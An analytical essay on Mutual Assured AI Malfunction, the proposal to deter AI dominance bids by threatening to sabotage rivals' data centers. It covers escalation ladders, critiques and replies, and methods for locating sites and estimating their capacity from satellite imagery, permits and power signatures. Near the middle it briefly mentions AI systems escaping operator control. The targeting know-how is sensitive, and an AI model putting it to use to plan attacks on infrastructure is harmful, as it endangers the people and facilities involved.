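# Data-center visibility in proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage

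## Deterrence by sabotage and the data centers it depends on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff between states that compete in artificial intelligence. Each state would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, set out the idea in March 2025. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about a hypothetical kind of AI that would surpass humans in nearly every domain. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the other would strike back.

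Much of the threatened sabotage would target data centers, which house the chips that developers use to train AI models. A state cannot credibly threaten a data center it does not know about, and it gains little from knowing about hundreds if it cannot tell which few matter. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore depends on visibility, meaning what a rival can know about a training site's location, size, user, present use and progress.

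### Frontier training

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through it, or gives it practice tasks, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to improve the outputs. Training the most capable models of the day, called frontier training, takes so many arithmetic operations that developers divide them among tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

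The chips have to work in step. Each handles part of the data or part of the model, and the system must repeatedly combine their results before it can continue. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so developers have strong reasons to put the chips close together, in one building or on a campus of adjoining buildings. The term "training site" covers both.

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories modeled the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier AI data centers in the United States and China, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The Project Rainier site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic share, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors. It draws an estimated 751 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 600,000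 American homes. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. The chips turn nearly all that electricity into heat, so the sites need elaborate cooling. A single rack of AI chips consumes between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and racks above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, so an older data center must be rebuilt to house them. A site's size is usually measured by its electric power, and "capacity" below means the megawatts that a site can supply to its computers.

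Size matters to a developer in a hurry because a larger site can finish a training run much sooner. In the researchers' model, a standard cabinet of 32 GPUs performs about 128 petaFLOPS, or four million billion operations a second for each GPU. The equivalent of 471,000 of these GPUs would have a nominal speed of almost 1.9 zettaFLOPS (a zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion operations a second). If a training run needs 10²⁷ operations and the chips manage a third of their nominal speed, the whole site would finish the run in about eighteen days, while a site with a tenth of the chips would take six months.

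The same data-center hardware can train AI models, answer paying users' questions, run experiments or serve customers who have no interest in frontier models. The building and its power lines can stay the same when the work changes.

### Denial and punishment

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, describes deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive. The deterring state draws a red line by stating or implying that it will impose the penalty in response to a particular act.

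MIRI's example is the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. Washington keeps its exact intentions vague, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat includes military intervention and severe economic consequences. The United States would know quickly if an invasion had begun, but under MAIM a violation may be harder to detect.

MIRI lists seven conditions for such a threat to work. Three concern the red line. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The threatened state must also believe that the deterrer has both the means and the will to carry out the threat. The cost must exceed what the threatened state hopes to gain, and that state must weigh costs and benefits when it decides, although it need not be perfectly rational.

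Deterrence by denial makes an act less attractive by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invader would probably lose. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the aggressor worse off even if it succeeds, as when states promise economic sanctions against any country that seizes its neighbor's territory. MIRI, drawing on the strategist Michael Mazarr, adds that analysts often consider credible denial more stable and less escalatory than punishment.

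Nuclear deterrence rested mostly on punishment. An attacker would have lost its own cities, and the victim could retaliate after being struck as long as enough of its weapons survived. MAIM differs from that model more than its name suggests. It relies mainly on denial, and the response has to come before the rival's project succeeds, since a successful project might leave nobody able to respond. The sabotage would be a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. The threatening state must therefore learn about the project from outside, before it is finished, and probably against its owner's wishes.

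### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the technology, and every state's security, including its own, if it loses control. Because both outcomes endanger the rivals, they conclude that those rivals would probably threaten or carry out sabotage, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy, along with keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state actors, and using AI to strengthen the state's own economy and armed forces.

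Rivals would sabotage projects the paper calls "destabilizing", meaning those that could upset the balance of power by producing powerful new capabilities. MIRI observes that the paper does not define this red line precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example, in a post on X, of a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI systems would design a successor better at the work than itself. He considers it the most credible path to superintelligence and expects it to take months. The paper's appendix also lists "critical capabilities" that include autonomous AI research, highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology.

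The paper's escalation ladder orders a state's possible responses from least to most violent. The first step is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattack, and kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction by missiles or bombs. The last step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "maiming attack" for any attack, covert or open, that aims to disable a rival's AI project.

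MIRI gives two reasons for ordering the responses this way. A state under light attack has a chance to back down before a heavy one, and an attacker unsure whether a mild measure will work can try it before deciding whether a harsher one is necessary. MIRI also notes that the top of the ladder differs in kind from the rest, because attacks on other assets punish the rival, whereas attacks on the project itself keep the rival from reaching its goal. Espionage disables nothing, but the steps above it depend on the information it provides, because somebody has to decide which project to attack and when.

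Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a description of the present as well as a plan for governments to adopt. They call it "the default regime", and in their abstract they write that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers because of "the relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". On this view, any state that bids for dominance already risks sabotage, whether or not anyone has announced a doctrine.

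MAIM's proponents describe it as already in force, but they also advise states on how to make it stable. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, a stable regime needs clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to lead to a wider war. If MAIM is already in force, rivals must already be able to see and reach each other's training sites, whereas if states have yet to build it, they could try to create the visibility they lack. MIRI wrote in April 2025 that, apart from export controls, nobody had yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, and it left the explanation to future research.

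### Other proposals to stop AI projects by force

The idea of destroying a data center to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in TIME magazine in March 2023. He called for shutting down all large GPU clusters and training runs and capping the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would gradually lower the cap as developers learned to do more with less computing. They would also track every GPU sold and make immediate agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". After critics accused him of calling for nuclear war, he replied that he had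 not proposed nuclear strikes and had meant that states should be ready to destroy such a data center even if its owner had nuclear weapons.

Both schemes include an airstrike on a training site, but their politics differ. Yudkowsky wanted force to uphold a common ban and insisted that the matter not be framed as a conflict between national interests. MAIM relies on such a conflict, with each state watching the other because it fears the other's victory. Yudkowsky's red line is building a cluster, so an enforcer would mainly need to know that a large collection of chips existed. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a certain use of a cluster, which looks from the outside much like ordinary software work.

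According to MIRI's account of Yudkowsky's article, both depend on the assumption that outsiders can monitor and interrupt some stage of AI progress, and that interrupting it would forestall smarter-than-human systems.

A more recent proposal is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the CNAS Indo-Pacific Security Program and was a national security official under President Obama. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes doesn't forecast whether or when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers what Washington and Beijing would have to decide while both are pursuing it, when one is close to it, when only one has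 it, and when both do.

Stokes recommends that Washington find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. He also wants officials to use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Press coverage made the proposal sound more warlike. In *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, TechRadar quotes him as saying that sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that kinetic attack, a last resort, carries the most escalation risk. The headline presents that last resort as a recommendation. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* that talk of force against civilian infrastructure is indistinguishable from terrorism.

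Stokes's scheme follows the steps of the escalation ladder, but unlike MAIM, it concerns what one state might do to another and does not depend on mutual deterrence. Stokes is also less sure how much a state would gain from AGI. He argues that building it would not by itself bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. If the gains are smaller and slower to come, a state has less reason to risk a war over them.

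Stokes's proposal, however, has the same problem with visibility as MAIM. He warns that his phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither discrete nor observable. At an online event a week after publication, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify acting against Chinese data centers.

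### The argument in five premises

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not lay out their case as a formal argument, so readers have had to do it for them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy restates it as three claims leading to two conclusions. In his summary, great powers would fear for their security and survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and would therefore forcibly prevent it. A version that focuses on what a saboteur must be able to see and do has five premises.

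1. Frontier training needs a few very large sites.
2. Rivals can find those sites.
3. Rivals can tell which sites matter, and when.
4. Rivals can disable them in time.
5. Both sides know all this.

Conclusion: neither side attempts a bid for dominance.

The paper's choice of targets assumes that frontier training needs a few very large sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe attacks on data centers, and Delaney adds the energy infrastructure that supplies them. Such attacks stop a project only if it cannot continue elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise building data centers away from cities, which makes most sense for a few large sites whose locations a government could influence.

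Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say explicitly that rivals can find the sites. They criticize the idea of a crash program for superintelligence modeled on the Manhattan Project, with its work concentrated in a desert compound. They say the compound would be "easily observed by satellite" and treat this as one reason the program would provoke countermeasures. But this describes a single, enormous, purpose-built site, and they need something similar to be true of whatever sites a rival actually uses, including any it would prefer to hide.

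The paper gives less detail on how a rival would tell which sites matter, and when. An intelligence recursion takes place inside computers, so a satellite image of a building, its cooling plant and its power lines does not show whether the chips are being used to design the next model or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks claims that a recursion would be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage" and estimates that it would last for months. That estimate matters a great deal because it sets the time within which a rival would have to notice, decide and act. The paper also includes a way to get better information. A state could use the threat of maiming to demand inspections, so that it would not have to rely on espionage alone.

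Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals can disable the sites in time because sabotage is easy, which is also why they describe MAIM as already in force. They write that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume that competitors will maim its project before it nears completion. They acknowledge that a state might bury its data centers, but answer that this would be slow and very expensive. For deterrence by denial, disabling a site means setting the project back far enough, or often enough, that the rival gives up hope of finishing it.

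The plan for sabotage works as deterrence because each side is assumed to know all this. According to the Center for AI Safety, the threat of intervention alone could be enough to stop a destabilizing project. But the threat's effect depends on what the threatened state believes. A state that wrongly thinks its training site is secret will go ahead, and its rival must then either attack or give way. Even if the attack succeeds, deterrence will have failed. Conversely, a state that overrates its rival's satellites and spies might hold back for fear of an attack that the rival could never have carried out. Escalation protocols and transparency measures are meant to bring each side's beliefs closer to what the other can actually do.

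Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also requires MIRI's other conditions. Each side must be willing to carry out the threat despite the harm to itself, and each must judge that the chance of success does not justify the loss if rivals intervene. The second condition can be demanding. Suppose a state would gain *G* by completing its bid and lose *C* if rivals stopped it, both measured against leaving things as they are, and that rivals have a probability *s* of stopping it. The state loses on average by bidding only if *s* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If the gain is nine times the loss, rivals must have a better than 90 percent chance of stopping the project.

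That chance is the product of the chance that rivals find the site, the chance that they recognize its importance in time if they find it, and the chance that they then disable it. If the three chances are equal, each has to be about 97 percent for the product to reach 90 percent.

These figures are invented, and real governments do not decide by averages alone. MIRI points out that states are often averse to risk, and a cautious leadership might hold back at much lower odds of failure for fear of losing an enormous investment or causing an escalation. But a government that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first will see little value in the status quo, and may accept odds of failure that would otherwise deter it.

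## What a rival must know about a data center

To sabotage an AI project in time, a rival has to find the training site and recognize what is going on there before the work is finished. Doing so takes several kinds of knowledge, and a state can have some of them without the others. There are five:

1. Location: where the site stands.
2. Capacity: how many megawatts it can supply to its computers.
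3. User: which company or agency runs its work there, and on what share of the machines.
4. Present use: whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions, running experiments or doing something unrelated to frontier AI.
5. Progress: how far the work has come, and how capable the resulting models are.

A data center's location and capacity are physical facts that change over months, through construction. Who uses it depends on ownership and contracts. What it is used for can change overnight, because the operator can give the same chips a different job. A rival can learn little about the developer's progress from the site itself, because the evidence is in test results, internal messages and the judgment of the developer's staff.

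### What each step of the threat requires

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an escalation ladder that begins with espionage against a developer's internal communications, its employees' devices and its facilities. A spy service has to know who the developer is to do this, but it can manage without knowing where the chips are, since the people and messages it wants may be far from them. To sabotage a training run covertly, a rival also has to know that the run is under way and roughly how far it has got, but a saboteur who works through insiders or networks may still have little use for the site's location.

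An open cyberattack on a data center's cooling system, or on the power plant that supplies the site, requires knowing which site or plant to target. A missile strike requires the site's location, and the site's capacity indicates how much computing the other side would lose. An air force could plan the strike from those two facts without knowing whose models were inside. Broader hostilities require no knowledge of the site.

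Deciding whether to attack requires different information from carrying out the attack, because the threat is conditional. The threatened state is supposed to suffer sabotage only if it crosses the red line. When that line is a particular activity, such as fully automated AI research, the government making the threat needs to know what the data center is being used for now and how far the work has progressed, whichever weapon it plans to use. Otherwise the threatened state has little reason to hold back, because it may expect to be attacked even if it complies, or expect a violation to go unnoticed.

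### Location and capacity without the rest

Once a nation's AI capability takes the form of large data centers, Help Net Security writes, an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" it. Locating and measuring are the easier part. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, compiles a public database of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates capacity for all 96 sites and gives a street address for 82. It names the owner of the chips at 86 sites and the user at 71, and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. It also names a user in 161 of its 248 records of particular batches of chips. The database has no field for what the computers are doing or for the state of any model in training.

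The perfect score for capacity may partly reflect selection, since a site that nobody could measure would be less likely to get into the database. The compilers also estimate that they cover only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of their sites are in the United States. An intelligence agency has sources that they lack, but it would still find a data center's capacity easier to determine than its users, because photographs don't show rental contracts. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the compilers write that even after a perfect analysis of a data center, "we sometimes still don't know who uses it".

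Their records for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, show how closely an outsider can follow a building. In March 2026 they recorded two buildings in operation and a total capacity of 288 megawatts. Their current figure is 824 megawatts for the computers alone. They have no comparable records for the models that OpenAI develops there.

A data center's present use leaves physical traces. Because the chips in a training run work in step, the site's demand for electricity rises and falls about once a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, gives the example of Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, when power consumption across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts in an instant. Serving customers doesn't produce this shared rhythm, because the chips work on separate requests.

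Two groups have tested whether an inspector could use this difference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and distinguished training from serving and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the power feed of a whole facility. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of cases with no training run.

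Neither result helps a rival who watches from abroad. Gargiulo and Kulp write that their probe "requires physical access to the monitored hardware", and Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the operator cannot tamper with, at a site already under monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues also use synthetic data and warn that other work with a similar cycle would set off the detector. Even a flawless meter would establish only that somebody was training a model. It could not identify the developer or measure the model's abilities.

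### Four hard cases

A data center can serve a chatbot by day and train models by night. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, described such an arrangement in its account of a day in late February 2025, which appears in Atlas Cloud's *Cross Node Expert Parallelism*. DeepSeek says all its servers answer users during the busy daytime hours, and at night, when demand falls, it moves some of them to research and training. A rival could know the location, capacity and user of such a site and still be wrong, for part of every day, about its current use. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid maiming "datacenters that merely run consumer-facing AI services", but this site would fit that description only during the day. Knowing the timetable would not be enough, because every developer of AI models trains them. The rival would also have to know whether that night's training was bringing the developer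 close to something dangerous.

Epoch AI notes that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. An observer may therefore identify the provider but not the developer using its data center. That makes it hard to add up how much computing a developer has, or to judge whether the loss of one campus would stop its project or mostly harm the provider's other customers.

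Finding the machines that a particular AI system runs on is difficult even for a government on its own territory. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers whether US authorities could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It lists the difficulty of physically locating the system among five reasons a shutdown order might fail. The comparison is loose because an escaped system might be harder to trace than a rented training run, but US authorities could also demand records from American companies, which a foreign rival cannot do.

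The third case comes from *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when in fact it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The chips have a location and a potential computing capacity, but they are not yet in use, so there is no progress to measure. Washington needs to know what Beijing intends to do with them. Even a truthful answer would reassure Washington only for a while, since China could later use some of the cloud service's chips for training.

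Automated AI research on computers already in ordinary use is even harder to detect. A well-known developer, at a site known to every intelligence agency, could hand more and more of its research to AI systems running on its existing chips, without building or buying anything. Because these systems are finished models producing output, their power consumption would look much like that of a chatbot serving customers. Their experiments, and the training of the next model, would look like the experiments and training the developer was already doing. A rival could correctly identify the site's location, capacity and user and still miss the event that MAIM is meant to prevent.

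### What DeepSeek showed about hardware

Arnold sees four problems with the monitoring MAIM requires. Hardware is a poor proxy for progress; progress may come faster than anyone can observe it; there are too many laboratories to watch; and the spying required could provoke the other side.

Arnold argues that a state that counts only computing power, chips and data centers, which he calls the big three observables, can miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficiency with which models learn from data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on R1, and needed much less infrastructure, than American developers did for their frontier models, and it credited better algorithms, among other things. The release shook financial markets and the technology industry. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which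 reported that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised and inferred that the intelligence agencies had not warned them adequately.

According to *How DeepSeek Did It*, DeepSeek trained R1 and the related model V3 on a modest cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would probably draw only a few megawatts. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers write that companies such as Google, Meta and ByteDance have clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. V3 needed less computation partly because its design activates only some of the model for any given input. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

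Hendrycks and colleagues regard computing power as the best single indicator of AI capability. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and they say the underlying relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. The DeepSeek case is compatible with this, because a tenfold difference in efficiency barely affects a trend that long. But for an analyst judging one project, it is the difference between a 200-megawatt campus and a 20-megawatt one, and Epoch AI's compilers say their methods are more likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts.

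I think the episode supports a narrower conclusion than Arnold's, though. 

DeepSeek's R1 showed that a follower was closer to the leaders than many people had thought. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written after the release, still put China about six months behind the United States. MAIM is mainly concerned with a leader that breaks away, and if the largest advances still take the largest clusters, hardware should be a better guide to the leader's progress than to the followers'. The world also learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals would have no reason to publish, so outsiders might have only a count of its chips to go on. Officials' surprise at R1 does not prove that the analysts below them knew nothing.

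### Speed, numbers and spying

On speed, Arnold worries that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals had a clear picture. He refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. An accurate map of data centers would not help in such a case, because nothing on it would have changed.

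Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and more in allied European countries, some of them spread over several worksites. Having this many laboratories makes it harder to establish who is using which site and how far each developer has come. It does not by itself undermine the premise that frontier training is concentrated, because many laboratories need not mean many large training sites.

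Arnold thinks China can currently learn about American AI projects more easily than the United States can learn about Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. Chinese companies do release many of their models openly, which lets Americans study them after release. If Arnold is right, China would see far more than the United States, and a standoff meant to restrain both sides would restrain the Americans more.

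Even successful spying causes trouble. A rival can use the same access to judge a developer's progress or to steal secrets that would let the rival reach the goal first. Hendrycks and colleagues' example escalation ladder puts reading a developer's communications on the lowest step and groups stealing a model's weights with covert sabotage. A developer that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder was monitoring its progress or stealing its secrets. Arnold adds that a state with something to hide would strengthen its counterintelligence and might spread false information to make its AI program look less advanced. These measures would make it harder to learn how the data centers are being used and how far the program has progressed, but the data centers would be as easy to find as before.

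### A red line that outsiders cannot watch

MIRI makes a related objection to the red line itself. If states wait until a rival has deployed AI systems that can do fully automated research, they are reacting as late as possible. MIRI sees very little separating an acceptable activity, such as letting AI systems write software on their own, from a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. To act between those two points, a state would have to monitor its rival more precisely and respond faster than MIRI considers practically possible.

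A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing, and MIRI compares it to the problem of deterring gradual encroachment in Ukraine and Taiwan. Each new model makes AI researchers somewhat more productive, so there may be no particular day when assisted research becomes automated research. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable.

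Drawing the line earlier, at the development of models capable of automated research, does not solve the problem. According to MIRI, AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a developer that only wants a model that is better at programming will probably also get one that is better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training by adjusting it further or building software around it. A foreign government would have to make the same judgments from a distance, partly by interpreting spies' reports of the engineers' opinions.

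The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research were an effective policy. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A limit on the size of a data center is concrete, and a rival can check it by learning the data center's location and capacity. A ban on automated research is tied much more closely to that risk, but to check it a rival must know how the data center is being used and what progress the project has made.

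Hendrycks and colleagues propose to obtain that knowledge by threatening sabotage unless the rival accepts inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because the threat is supposed to be a response to a violation of the red line, and nobody can detect the violation without the inspections. A state could avoid this problem by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, but that would be a sort of blackmail, which the other side would have good reason to resist.

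### What the replies answer

Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) responds to Arnold, MIRI and others. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, the magazine that published both Arnold's critique and this reply.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines can deter without being exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Lawmakers use words such as "reasonable", which constrain behavior without a precise definition. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" means too little to work as a threshold, but they expect governments to clarify a vague line through continuing talks and, if talks fail, through mild acts of sabotage that signal displeasure.

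A vague red line is a fair answer to the demand for a sharp definition, and it has some force against salami slicing, since a state that does not know where the line is cannot safely go right up to it. It does not answer the objection about monitoring, because the threatening state must still be able to detect whatever the line refers to. Americans would notice if a cyberattack shut down their power grid, even if their response was uncertain, but a state may not know whether automated research has happened in a foreign data center.

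David Abecassis of MIRI argued that an intelligence recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections superintelligence arrives months to years after a recursion starts, which "would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt".

If superintelligence is *P* years away at the pace of human researchers and AI systems speed up research by a factor of *k*, the recursion lasts *P*/*k* years. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses a tenfold speedup as an example, which would compress ten years into one and three years into less than four months. But Hendrycks and Khoja also quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research "in a year, or a month". A decade in a month is a speedup of 120, which would cut three years of progress to about nine days.

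Training time is a reason to favor the longer estimates. If every generation required an eighteen-day run on a site the size of Project Rainier, the recursion could complete only about two generations in five weeks and twenty in a year. That limit weakens if the systems can improve themselves between runs, as MIRI's point about gains after training suggests they might. All these durations are projections, because nobody has yet carried out a recursion in the MAIM paper's sense.

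A rival has to notice a recursion before it can respond, so even a recursion lasting several months would leave it less time than that to act. If a six-month recursion goes undetected for four months, the rival has two months left to confirm the report, choose a response and carry it out. The estimate of months to years therefore answers Abecassis only if rivals detect the recursion early. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line. They suggest that the transparency measures MAIM encourages would then help states commit to earlier red lines.

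Their third reply is that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, because rivals would fear each other and might lash out on bad information. This is a reasonable comparison of the race with and without MAIM, and agreed escalation ladders and inspections might well make the race less dangerous. But it doesn't support the claim that deterrence already works. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM stabilizes the situation "without lengthy treaty negotiations", so long as states recognize their position. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures.

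Their most relevant reply on monitoring is the claim that security at most laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can obtain the information inside. Spies with that access could learn a project's user, present use and progress at once, without inferring them from buildings. Arnold agrees about American laboratories but thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to penetrate. A sympathetic commenter below Wildeford and Delaney's article made a similar concession, that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thought this was not yet a problem, given "terrible security and few frontier datacenters", but that states would eventually have to deal with it. Developers have their own commercial reasons to improve security, and each one that succeeds will leave foreign governments more dependent on what they can see from outside.

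## How large AI data centers are found and measured from outside

An outsider with a modest budget and no spies can learn the location and approximate size of many very large AI data centers. Operators remove the chips' heat with rows of fans and chillers, usually on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) calls this equipment a key reason analysts can discover large sites.

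The hub is the public database that supplied the previous section's figures on owners and users. Epoch AI already had a catalog of more than 500 AI computing clusters, analyzed in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but the catalog relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. Epoch AI built the hub to check such claims independently. The hub opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and now has 96.

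### Finding a site

The search normally starts with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. According to Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which charts the hub's data, the tip can also be a utility's list of customers waiting to connect to the grid. In one case, Epoch AI's analysts read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on buildings that could have been data centers. They confirmed the identification by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

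From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Analysts tell them apart by a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These signs vary by country. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a plain rectangular building, and operators in the Gulf may do the same because of the heat, so an observer used to American sites could overlook the substation.

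The Federation of American Scientists' analyst concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize unless the observer already knows where to look. The Mississippi search is consistent with this, since Epoch AI's team knew the county and had an Amazon building to match. The team sometimes finds a site by accident, but in New Albany, Ohio, it was already searching the right business park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

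Once they have a location, the analysts turn to official documents. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments publish these online. The permit lists at least the number of generators and the power of each, and often includes blueprints, an address and the facility's owner. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site at peak power, so the generators' combined power gives a quick estimate of the site's size. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the owners of the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run the whole site.

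### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI illustrates its method with a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A high-resolution image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The analysts had collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that uses a unit's type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area to estimate how much heat it can remove. The formula gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for the Omaha building, or about 30 megawatts per tower.

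A permit lists the towers' nominal flow as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling, and a ton is 4,396 watts. That gives 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of the estimate from the photograph.

The analysts have learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the formula came very close in both. But manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be twice or half what the formula predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, and a photograph cannot show the fans' speed. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the formula gave between 77 and 118 percent of it. They had adjusted the formula to fit such reference data, so it may do worse on a site they have never checked. The permit confirms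 only the towers' rating, not that Google uses all of it.

The next step converts cooling into electricity for computers. The towers also remove heat from lights and power supplies, so the analysts divide the cooling capacity by an overhead:

power for computers = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead must be between 1 and the ratio of the whole site's peak power to its computers' power, which the analysts assume is 1.2 for Google. The Omaha building's computers could therefore draw 175 to 210 megawatts. An overhead of 1.1, the midpoint, gives 191 megawatts.

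To get a number of chips, the analysts divide again:

number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the other equipment that each chip needs, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The photograph does not show which chips are inside, so the analysts infer this from estimates of which chips each company owns, and assume that a company starts using new chips about three months after buying them. The Omaha building could run about 110,000 chips if each drew one kilowatt, or about 157,000 if each drew 0.7 kilowatts, like Nvidia's older H100.

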